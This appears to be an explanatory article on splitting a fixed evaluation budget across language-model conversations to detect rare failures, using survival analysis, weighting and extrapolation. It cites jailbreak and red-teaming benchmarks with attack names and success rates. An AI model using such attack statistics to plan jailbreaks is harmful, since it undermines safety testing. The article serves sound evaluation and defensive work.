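# Splitting a fixed evaluation budget across conversations when the target event is rare

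## Why an even split of the budget misses rare events

Developers and outside testers evaluate a language model by sending it prompts and examining its replies. Often they are looking for behaviour that appears only once in many thousands of replies, such as insulting a user who made a harmless request or disclosing someone's private data. Generating and checking each reply takes money and computing time, so evaluators have to decide how many replies to collect for each prompt. This decision affects both how many failures they find and what the resulting count means.

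Rare failures matter because people use a model far more than anyone tests it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. A failure that occurs once in a million replies will appear most days in a service that gives several million replies a day, but an evaluator whose budget is 20,000 replies will probably not see it.

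### Turns, events and censoring

The evaluator starts with a set of prompts and opens a conversation from each one. A conversation may be a real exchange of messages or the same prompt sent repeatedly. A *turn* is one reply together with its scoring. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, another model, a program or a person, scores each reply by deciding whether it contains the *target event*, the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. The *budget*, B, is the total number of turns the evaluator can run.

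Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) ran an evaluation of this type in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They asked a language model to complete the first halves of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 99,442 sentences, and judged the replies with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The experiment took about 30 million replies, so they used a small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

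Their paper also studies when the first unsafe reply will come, rather than how probable an unsafe reply is. The *time-to-event*, T, is the number of turns until the first target event in a conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) likewise treats attacks on AI agents as a "budgeted time-to-first-jailbreak process", where a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules. Unlike a single probability per reply, T still makes sense when replies depend on one another, as they do when an attacker learns from each refusal.

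The evaluator often cannot observe T because the budget runs out first. If no event has occurred after C turns, the evaluator stops the conversation, and C is its *censoring time*. The record then holds the smaller of T and C, plus a mark for whether the event occurred. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), which applies the same approach to the number of steps an AI agent needs to finish a task, describes the ambiguity that makes the mark necessary. With a limit of 20 turns, a record of "20" can mean that the event occurred on turn 20 or that it had not occurred yet. In the second case, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than 20. Statisticians call such a record right-censored, and it is not evidence that the event would never have occurred.

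Two functions describe how T behaves. The *hazard* h(t) is the probability that the event occurs at turn t, given that it has not occurred earlier. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a conversation gets past turn t without an event, and it is a product of the chances of getting past each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on the first three turns, S(3) is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used these definitions in *Time-to-Inconsistency* on 36,951 turns from nine models. They defined the event as the first turn on which a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user, and censored conversations in which this had not happened after eight turns.

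The simplest case is a hazard that stays at p on every turn. The event first occurs at turn t if the conversation goes t − 1 turns without it and then produces it, which has probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p. This is the geometric distribution, with mean 1/p and survival function (1 − p)^t. It fits well when the evaluator sends the same prompt afresh each time and the replies are independent.

A constant hazard may fit badly when someone is steering the conversation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark where an attacking model changes its approach after seeing earlier replies, attacks succeed 0–1% of the time on the first attacker turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds, so an evaluator who stopped after one turn would have seen almost no successes. A constant hazard of 1% a round would give 14% over 15 rounds, which could account for much of that range. Reaching 19% would take a constant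 hazard of about 1.4%, which is higher than the first-turn rate and suggests that for some pairings the hazard rises as the attacker learns.

### How many turns a rare event takes

Under a constant hazard p, the probability of n turns without an event is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of at least one event needs this to be no more than 0.05, and so needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

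where the 3 comes from ln 0.05 being almost exactly −3. At p = 0.01 the answer is 299 turns, at p = 0.001 it is 2,995, and at p = 0.0001 it is about 30,000. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model with an unsafe probability of one in a million and a budget of ten replies per prompt. Being fairly sure of one unsafe reply to such a prompt would take three million replies. Ten replies will produce one for about one prompt in 100,000.

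These figures are only for seeing a single event. Measuring the rate takes far more turns. *SCARCE* (2026) puts the requirement for plain sampling at 100/p draws, or a million turns at p = 0.0001. With that many draws, the evaluator expects 100 events, and the standard error is about a tenth of the rate.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on p when an evaluation finds no events. If n independent trials produce no event, the upper 95% confidence limit for p is about 3/n, because with any larger p the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5%. Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering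 and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, provided that n exceeded 30.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, the practice of testing a model by attacking it. AdvBench, a common red-teaming benchmark, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts the upper limit on the harm rate at roughly 0.58%. That is decent evidence against a rate of 1%, but it provides almost no evidence for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%, because Kaur calculates that a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%.

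The limit applies to a single trial, and what it implies for many trials depends on how they combine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and that fails all ten test runs at each. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before the test results no longer support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its probability of completing the task is at most 1 in 100. The paper's analytic bound allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, which the test runs cannot check.

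If a single prompt in an ordinary evaluation produces no event in twenty turns, the rule gives an upper limit of about 14% per turn on the event's rate. With that few turns, a prompt that fails once in fifty replies will usually pass, and so will one that fails once in 100,000.

### A thousand prompts and 20,000 turns

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts and a budget of 20,000 turns. Ten of the prompts are risky, with a constant hazard of 0.02. The other 990 have a hazard of 0.00001. The evaluator does not know which prompts are risky.

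An even split gives each prompt 20 turns. A risky prompt then produces at least one event with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33, so the ten risky prompts together yield 3.3 conversations with an event on average. The 990 safer prompts receive 19,800 of the 20,000 turns and add 0.2, for a total of about 3.5. On average, about two out of three risky prompts produce no event during the test.

Now suppose the evaluator has a risk score for each prompt, perhaps from a classifier that reads it. The evaluator gives every prompt five turns, which uses 5,000, and splits the remaining 15,000 among the 100 prompts with the highest scores, 150 more turns each. If all ten risky prompts are among those 100, each of them has up to 155 turns and produces an event with probability 0.96. The expected total rises to about 9.7. Because a conversation stops at its first event, about 1,070 of the 20,000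 turns are left over on average. An even split would need just over 100 turns per prompt to match this total, about five times the budget.

The gain comes from the difference in hazards. The chance that a risky prompt produces its first event on exactly its 155th turn is 0.02 × 0.98^154, or about 0.0009. That is still some 90 times the chance of an event on a turn with a safer prompt. The 150 extra turns come from the formula 3/p with p = 0.02. The same formula gives 300,000 turns for one of the safer prompts.

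All of this depends on the score, as the expected numbers of conversations with an event show:

| Allocation | Risky prompts | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns for every prompt | 3.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 turns each, 150 more for the top 100; all ten risky prompts in the top 100 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| The same, with three risky prompts in the top 100 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| The same, with one risky prompt in the top 100 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

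Picking the 100 prompts at random would catch one risky prompt on average, so the last row shows roughly the result of using a worthless score, which is clearly worse than the even split. The uneven allocation does better than the even split only if the score places at least three of the ten risky prompts in the top 100. An evaluator with no reason to trust the score should probably not use it to allocate the budget.

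The uneven design's 9.7 in 1,000 is also not an event rate. If every conversation ran for five turns, about 1.0 in 1,000 would contain an event; at 20 turns the figure is 3.5, and at 155 turns it is 11.1. The uneven design mixes conversations of different lengths, chosen for their risk, so its count does not estimate any of these rates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count can be interpreted only together with its sampling rule. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly warns that when attack methods are compared, a higher success rate may reflect more turns and retries rather than a better method.

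Mixing prompts of different risk also distorts the hazard. If the evaluator pools all 1,000 conversations and runs them for 155 turns, the average hazard among those still without an event drops from 0.00021 to about 0.00002. The average drops because most of the risky prompts have had their event and left the pool, not because any prompt has become safer.

### Letting one conversation stand for several

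An evaluator can run some prompts longer than others and still report a valid rate if they choose those prompts at random, with known probabilities. They then weight each observation by one divided by the probability of making it, a method called *inverse probability weighting*.

An evaluator wants to estimate how many of 100 prompts would produce an event within 50 turns. A score marks half of the prompts as high-risk. The evaluator runs all 50 of these and runs each of the other 50 with probability 0.2, which gives about ten more conversations. If four events occur in the first group and two in the second, the raw rate is 6 events in 60 conversations, or 10%. This rate gives high-risk prompts too much weight, because they make up 50 of the 60 conversations but only half of the prompts. To correct for this, the evaluator counts each conversation from the second group five times, because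 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is then 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 events in 100 prompts.

The estimate is right on average because a low-risk prompt that would produce an event contributes 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore 1, the same as if the evaluator had run every prompt. This requires that the draw not depend on how the conversation would have gone. An evaluator who cuts conversations short because the replies look harmless breaks this condition, and correcting the resulting bias takes further work.

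Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. If a prompt that would produce the event is run with probability π, its weighted contribution has variance 1/π − 1, which is 4 at π = 0.2 and 49 at π = 0.02. Weighting cannot correct for prompts that have zero probability of being run. In the 1,000-prompt example, the 900 prompts outside the top 100 have no chance of going past turn five, so the evaluator cannot learn from the data what they would have done later. The evaluator could give each of them a 2% chance of 150 more turns, but that would take about 2,700 turns away from the top 100, and a single late event among the 900 would add 50 to the estimate.

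### Where the ideas come from

The concepts of time-to-event and hazard, and the methods for handling censoring, come from survival analysis, which developed in biostatistics and reliability engineering. Davidov and colleagues trace its methods back to the estimator that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 for right-censored data. In a clinical trial, patients withdraw for their own reasons, so the statistician has to estimate how likely that was. An evaluator of a language model sets the censoring times and so knows the probabilities exactly. Because the evaluator controls these times, they can also draw on the optimal design of experiments, the study of where to take observations so that an estimate varies as little as possible. Davidov and colleagues use it to tighten a lower predictive bound, which is a number of turns that a new prompt should get through without an event. A third source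 is work on bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies the order in which to try attacks from a fixed library, cites work of this kind. Bandit rules are hard to combine with weighting, because sending nearly every turn to prompts that look productive is a good way to find more events but leaves the other prompts with tiny probabilities of a long run, and therefore with enormous weights.

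## Choosing what to report, how long to run and what counts as cost

In the thousand-prompt example, the allocation that found the most events produced a count that did not estimate any rate. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to report, which also determines how long the conversations have to run and which costs to limit.

### Four aims

Some evaluators only want to find an event, for instance so that developers can fix the failure. They should put turns where the hazard seems highest and stop each conversation at its first event. They can also change their plan as results come in, because they report a list of failures rather than a rate. Using a variety of attackers also helps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although the three presumably also ran three times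 as many conversations.

A second aim is to estimate the share of conversations in which the event occurs within H turns, where H is the *horizon*. This requires conversations that reach turn H, on prompts drawn with known probabilities. With H = 50, a budget of 20,000 turns covers 400 randomly chosen prompts. If the true share is 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Splitting the same budget evenly over 1,000 prompts stops every conversation at turn 20 and so gives no information about turns 21 to 50.

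An evaluator may instead want a lower predictive bound on the number of turns before the event for each new prompt. With 90% coverage, about nine in ten new conversations should get through the number of turns predicted for them without the event. If a conversation stops at turn 20 without an event, the evaluator cannot tell whether a predicted bound of 40 was right. The evaluator therefore needs some long runs, and a reasonable starting design gives each of the 1,000 prompts a one-in-ten chance of a 200-turn run.

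The last aim is to compare models. The evaluator should use the same prompts, turn limits and judge for every model, and should not tune the allocation to one model's failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded in 8.3% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% with GPT-5.4, which the paper treats as equivalent. But on one scenario, the rates were 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who moved turns to that scenario because attacks on Opus often succeeded there would make Opus look like the weaker model.

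*Helpful to a Fault* compares attack languages with a method that would also work for comparing models. It fits a Cox model, in which changing the language multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. Each harmful task has its own baseline hazard, so languages are compared only within a task. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% interval for the hazard in Urdu relative to English was 1.18 to 2.08, so Urdu attacks probably succeeded sooner.

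Comparing two models' rates takes many more events than a search does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate is double the other's, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 24/p independent conversations with each model, where p is the lower rate. With that many conversations, the evaluator can expect about 24 events from the safer model.

### Estimating the event share when some conversations stop early

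When conversations stop at different turns, the plain share with an event is too low, because some of the others stopped before they could have one. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects this by working out survival one turn at a time, using only the conversations still running at that turn:

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

Here n_k is the number of conversations that start turn k with no earlier event, and d_k is the number that have their first event on that turn.

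Suppose ten conversations start. One has an event at turn 2, the evaluator stops two others after turn 3, and one has an event at turn 5. The other six complete turn 5 without an event.

| Turn | Still running | Events | Share getting past the turn | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.771 |

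The estimated share with an event by turn 5 is 1 − 0.771, or 22.9%. Assuming that the two stopped conversations would have stayed safe gives the naive figure of 2 in 10, or 20%. Leaving them out gives 2 in 8, or 25%, which is too high because it ignores the fact that both got past turn 3.

The correction is a form of weighting. After turn 3, the seven remaining conversations represent nine, so each counts as 9/7 of a conversation. The event at turn 2 adds 0.1 to the event share and the event at turn 5 adds 0.1 × 9/7, or 0.129, for a total of 0.229. Like inverse probability weighting, the correction requires that the evaluator did not stop the two conversations because of their replies.

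Greenwood's formula gives the variance of the estimate:

Var(Ŝ(t)) = Ŝ(t)² × the sum over turns k ≤ t of d_k / (n_k(n_k − d_k)).

In the example, the sum is 1/90 + 1/42, and the standard error is about 14 percentage points. An interval of Ŝ plus or minus two standard errors can fall below 0 or above 1 when events are few. *Helpful to a Fault* avoids this by forming the interval for log(−log Ŝ) and converting back. For the ten conversations, the resulting interval for the event share is 6% to 66%.

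*Helpful to a Fault* applies the Kaplan–Meier estimate to AI agents that use tools. Its main experiments try up to ten attack strategies on each of 176 harmful prompts, with up to ten turns per strategy. Time in this analysis is the number of strategies tried, so a time of 3 can mean up to 30 turns. Every prompt without a success is censored after the tenth strategy. Because no prompt is censored earlier, the estimate equals the plain share of prompts without a success. Kaplan–Meier would matter if the evaluators had given some prompts fewer strategies than others. The 176 prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks, so an interval that treats them as independent is likely to be too narrow.

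The paper summarises each curve by adding up the share of prompts on which the model has failed after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. Two models that each fail on half the prompts score 5 if every failure comes at the first strategy, and 0.5 if every failure comes at the tenth. The sum therefore separates models that end with the same share but fail at different points, though it still depends on the limit of ten strategies.

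### How results change with the horizon

The share of conversations with an event is hard to interpret without its horizon, as the gap between one turn and 15 rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries* showed. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of calls allowed. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attack methods, giving each the same number of calls to the model under attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 harmful requests, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls and BoN on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. He and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against calls.

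Curves like these can cross when two methods spread risk differently over the prompts. Suppose method A has a hazard of 0.5 on 60% of prompts and zero on the rest, while method B has a hazard of 0.05 on all of them. After five turns, A has succeeded on 58% of prompts and B on 23%. After 100 turns, A is at 60% and B at 99%, a reversal that an evaluator who saw only the first five turns would have no reason to expect.

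*MT-JailBench* ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with at most 10. These are the success rates against GPT-5, in per cent:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | At most 10 | At most 10, three judges agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
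| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

CoA leads by 10 points with the larger budget and trails FITD by almost 20 with the smaller one. The last column shows that the choice of judge can matter even more. The smaller budget also limited retries and ruled out restarts, so the horizon alone does not explain the drop from the first column to the second. Small differences are probably noise. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo did 5 points better with the smaller budget, but with 159 behaviours that is about one standard error if the two runs are independent.

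Rankings do not always change. In *Helpful to a Fault*, the order of the five tested models was consistent across the numbers of strategies tried. But an evaluator can't know whether the ranking changes without measuring the curve.

The horizon should match the use the evaluation is meant to represent, such as the length of real conversations or the number of attempts an attacker could make. The evaluator should choose it before seeing results, since otherwise they could pick the horizon that gives the result they want. With a fixed budget, a longer horizon also means fewer conversations. With 20,000 turns, the evaluator can run 1,000 conversations of 20 turns but only 200 of 100 turns, which makes the standard error of a share of a given size more than twice as large.

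### What to count as cost

Counting turns is simple, but later turns usually cost more because the model has to process the whole conversation again before each reply. If each exchange adds 300 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), a 20-turn conversation requires processing 63,000 tokens, while 20 separate one-turn conversations require 6,000. Storing earlier computation narrows this gap. Without such storage, an evaluator who pays by the token but budgets by the turn will spend far more than planned on long conversations.

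Judging replies and writing attacks also use some of the budget. In *Helpful to a Fault*, each turn takes at least three model calls: one to write the attacker's message, one to generate the reply, and one to check whether the reply is a refusal. If the reply is not a refusal, another judge checks whether the agent has completed the current step. If people judge the replies, their time may be the main limit, and the evaluator should then measure the budget in judged replies. Judging only the last reply of each conversation saves money but doesn't show at which turn the event occurred, which a survival estimate requires.

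He and colleagues count calls to the tested model and report calls to the attacking model separately. They argue that every attack needs calls to the tested model, that providers restrict these calls, and that anyone can count them, whereas the computation inside a closed model is hard to estimate. The separate counts show that the attack that needed the fewest calls to the tested models, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of the attacking model. For an evaluator with a fixed sum of money, though, a single total in dollars is probably the better constraint, with the separate counts reported beside it.

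Evaluators also have to distinguish turns allotted from turns used. A conversation that stops at its first event uses (1 − (1 − p)^C)/p turns on average, where p is the prompt's hazard and C is the turn limit. With C = 155, that is about 48 turns if p = 0.02 and almost 155 if p = 0.00001. When events are rare, nearly every conversation runs to its limit, so an evaluator can plan on the allotted number and treat any unused turns as a small reserve. The difference is large when events are more common. Under a limit of 100 calls, He and colleagues found that BoN used 27.4 calls on average against Llama 3.1 8B and 64.2 against GPT-4o.

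Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, penalise each success according to the number of extra calls K, because each call gives the attacked system another chance to detect the attack. A success scores 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², where N is the largest number of extra calls allowed, and a failure scores 0. For the PAIR attack, the plain success rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the penalised rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each penalised rate is exactly 0.8 times the plain one, as it would be if every success were charged for the full allowance. Menon and Cheng state that PAIR used its full budget of 20 iterations in their experiments, so the penalty does not measure how early PAIR could have succeeded.

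The final choice is whether to stay within the budget on average or never exceed it. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts gets five turns and then, with probability 0.1, 150 more. Ignoring early stops, the expected total is 5,000 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 150 = 20,000 turns. If the evaluator draws separately for each prompt, the number of long runs has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.5, so the total has a standard deviation of about 1,400 turns. The evaluation would exceed a 20,000-turn budget almost half the time.

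An evaluator can keep to a strict limit in two simple ways. The first is to lower the probability to 0.085, which keeps the risk of exceeding the limit to about 5% and leaves about 2,250 turns unused on average. The second is to draw exactly 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random. Each prompt still has a probability of 0.1, and the total cannot exceed 20,000 turns. However, the draws are no longer independent, because choosing one prompt makes the others slightly less likely to be chosen, and some statistical guarantees assume independent draws. Running prompts in a fixed order until the turns run out is worse than either method, because prompts at the end of the list may have no chance of a long run.

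### Checking that the budget is large enough

*Adaptive Adversaries* illustrates what an even split yields in practice. Its 945 published conversations cover 21 scenarios and nine pairings of attacker and defender, with five conversations per combination and up to 15 rounds in each conversation. Each defending model therefore faced 15 conversations per scenario and 315 in all. The 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to 26 successful attacks. Nine of these, about a third, came from the single scenario with a 60% success rate, which received one twenty-first of the conversations. For a scenario in which all 15 attacks failed, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is still 18%.

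When events are rarer, the whole evaluation may produce none. Before choosing an allocation, the evaluator should calculate how many events the best plausible allocation would produce. If prompt i has hazard p_i and gets n_i turns, the expected number of conversations with an event is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^(n_i) over all prompts. A quick upper limit is the budget multiplied by the highest plausible hazard. If the expected number is below about three, choosing a better allocation is not enough, because even the best design has more than roughly a 5% chance of finding nothing.

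If the ten risky prompts in the thousand-prompt example have a hazard of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the design with 150 extra turns for the top 100 prompts yields about 0.5 conversations with an event, even if all ten are in the top 100. An evaluator who knew which ten were risky could give each of them 2,000 turns and expect 3.3. Few risk scores are that good, so this budget fails the test.

Passing the test is enough only for the first aim. With three expected events, the standard error of an estimated rate is about 58% of the rate. An evaluator whose budget fails the test can run more turns, choose prompts that are more likely to provoke the event, look for a milder and more common event that tends to precede it, or extrapolate.

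### Extrapolating from a small sample

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that uses the results of a small number of attempts per prompt to predict how many prompts will produce an event in a large number of attempts. SABER assumes that each prompt has its own fixed probability θ of an event per attempt and that attempts are independent. It also assumes that θ varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β.

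A prompt gets through N attempts without an event with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N, the share of prompts F(N) that have had at least one event:

F(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For any one prompt, the chance of having had no event falls exponentially. The average over prompts falls more slowly, as a power of N, because the riskier prompts drop out first, as in the thousand-prompt example. A small α means that many prompts have a θ near zero, so progress is slow. (The paper at one point describes the effect of α the other way round, but its own formula for the number of attempts required agrees with the description here.)

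To use the method, the evaluator runs n attempts on each prompt, counts the events, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The best-performing version then starts from the observed share F(n):

F(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of prompts have had an event after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. That figure appears in the paper's abstract and matches the average of the twelve errors in its results table, but the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed frequency as its true θ, had an error of 12.04 points, because any request with no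 event in 100 attempts gets θ = 0 and its predicted success rate stays at zero however many more attempts are made.

The method's errors were larger when the number of attempts varied at random from prompt to prompt than when every prompt got the same number, with the average held equal. Halving the number of prompts to 80 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and halving the attempts per prompt from 100 to 50 raised it from 1.8 to 2.3, so neither way of halving the budget was clearly better.

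These tests do not show that SABER works for rare events, because the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100% in all twelve. The estimate also depends most on the Beta assumption where the data are weakest. A prompt with θ = 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no event in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. If it produces none in the first 100, the data can't distinguish it from a prompt that can never produce the event. The estimated number of each therefore comes from the fitted Beta distribution, which assumes that no prompts are immune. If 30% of prompts were immune, at most 70% could ever produce the event, but the formula in the example gives 84% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 10,000.

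Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate fraction of immune prompts, but both versions will often fit a small sample about equally well. If the sample contains no events, the best fit pushes α towards zero and predicts that none will ever occur. The fitted values apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of prompts that produced them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to more prompts rather than more attempts per prompt. They start from the probability p that a single reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour. For most of their experiments, they choose a specific harmful output in advance and calculate the probability that the model assigns to it, instead of waiting for the behaviour to occur. This takes one pass through the model and can detect a p of one in a million. However, it requires access to the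 model's token probabilities, and the chosen output is only a proxy for the behaviour as a whole.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line predicts the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks to two-thirds of its size with each tenfold increase, so the forecast p is about 0.002 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

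The tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

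A forecast from ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the sample, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes that later prompts come from the same source. An evaluator without token probabilities would have to estimate each p by repeated sampling. The ten highest estimates would then include some that were high by chance, which biases the forecast upward. Sampling those ten prompts again would reduce the bias but use turns from the same budget, and a prompt with p = 10⁻⁶ would still show no events.

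## Setting the allocation before the run starts

An evaluator who wants a lower predictive bound can fix the whole allocation before the first conversation begins. In Davidov and colleagues' design, a model predicts how soon each prompt will produce an event, and the evaluator uses the prediction to set each conversation's maximum length and its probability of being run. Because the evaluator knows these probabilities exactly, inverse probability weighting can account for the conversations that never ran. The bound stays approximately valid even when the predictions are poor, but the formal guarantee is weak unless there are many prompts.

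### Predictive bounds from censored data

The design builds on conformalised survival analysis, which Candès, Lei and Ren introduced in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021). Conformal methods use held-out data to correct any model's predictions so that they reach a stated coverage, even if the model is inaccurate. The paper's main application used data on 14,861 people in the UK Biobank who had tested positive for COVID-19, 484 of whom had died, to predict a minimum survival time for each patient.

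The predictions in question are quantiles of T. The τ-quantile for a prompt is the turn by which the event has occurred with probability τ. Under a constant hazard p it is

q(τ) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

At τ = 0.1 this gives 6 turns for a hazard of 0.02, 106 turns for 0.001 and 10,536 turns for 0.00001. An evaluator who knew these numbers could report them as 90% bounds, since the event comes before that turn in at most one conversation in ten. (A bound of L counts as correct if T is at least L, so the event may fall on turn L itself.)

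The evaluator only has a model's estimates of the quantiles, and these can be badly off. In simulations by Candès and colleagues, bounds taken straight from standard survival models, including the Cox model, mostly fell short of the intended 90% coverage. If T were known for every held-out case, the evaluator could simply lower the predictions until the event came before the prediction in no more than one case in ten. But many held-out conversations are censored before the predicted turn, so the evaluator can't tell whether the event would have come before it.

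One safe answer is to use a lower bound on the observed time, the smaller of T and C, since T is never less than that. But this bound can be extremely conservative. Suppose a prompt has a hazard of 0.001 and the evaluator stops conversations at random, after 20 turns on average. The 0.1-quantile of T is 106 turns, while that of the observed time is 3. Candès and colleagues proved that no method can do better without some knowledge of how the censoring times arise, because any bound on T that is valid for every possible distribution is also a valid bound on the observed time.

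They address this by using the censoring mechanism. They keep only the records whose censoring time reaches some threshold, and weight each one by one divided by the probability of reaching it. In medical data, researchers have to estimate that probability, so the coverage holds only approximately, provided that either the censoring probabilities or the quantiles of T are well estimated.

A single threshold works badly when follow-up times differ a lot between groups, because a high threshold discards nearly everyone with short follow-up and a low one makes the bounds too cautious for everyone else. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the threshold vary with the case. For each level τ, the method estimates how often the event comes before the model's predicted τ-quantile, again with weights, using only cases whose censoring time is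 at least as long as that quantile. It then uses the largest τ for which the estimate is acceptable. If the model is overconfident, a 90% bound might use its predicted 0.06-quantile instead of its 0.1-quantile.

Davidov and colleagues keep this procedure, but in their setting the evaluator of a language model chooses the censoring times. The evaluator therefore does not have to estimate the weights and can choose censoring times that make them small.

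### From a prompt to a bound

The evaluator divides the prompts into a training set and a calibration set. They generate a fixed number of replies for every training prompt and fit a model that predicts the event's per-turn probability from the prompt's text. The formula above turns that probability into a quantile at any level. The formula assumes repeated independent replies to the same prompt, but the calibration does not depend on that assumption. An evaluator of real multi-turn conversations could substitute a model that allows this probability to change from turn to turn.

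The evaluator next chooses a *prior quantile level*, the highest τ they are prepared to consider. With an accurate model and a 90% target, the calibrated level would be near 0.1, so the prior level should be somewhat higher in case the model is too pessimistic. Davidov and colleagues suggest 0.2 for a reasonably accurate model, although their own experiments use about 0.56. For a prompt with a small hazard, running to the 0.56-quantile takes about 3.7 times as many turns as running to the 0.2-quantile. Setting the prior level too low may shorten the bounds, but they remain valid.

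The model will predict very large quantiles for safe prompts, so the evaluator also caps runs at M turns. The run length f for each calibration prompt is the smaller of M and the predicted quantile at the prior level.

The evaluator then runs each calibration prompt either to its full run length or not at all. The chance that it runs is its *continuation probability*, π. A conversation that runs still ends early if the event occurs. The all-or-nothing rule avoids cutting conversations off before f, which would make them useless for testing the highest quantile levels. It also gives each prompt a single weight, 1/π, that applies at every level up to the prior one.

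With the results in hand, the evaluator estimates the *miscoverage* at each level τ, meaning the share of prompts for which the event comes before the predicted τ-quantile (capped at M):

estimated miscoverage at τ = (1/n) × the sum of 1/π over the prompts that ran and had the event before that turn,

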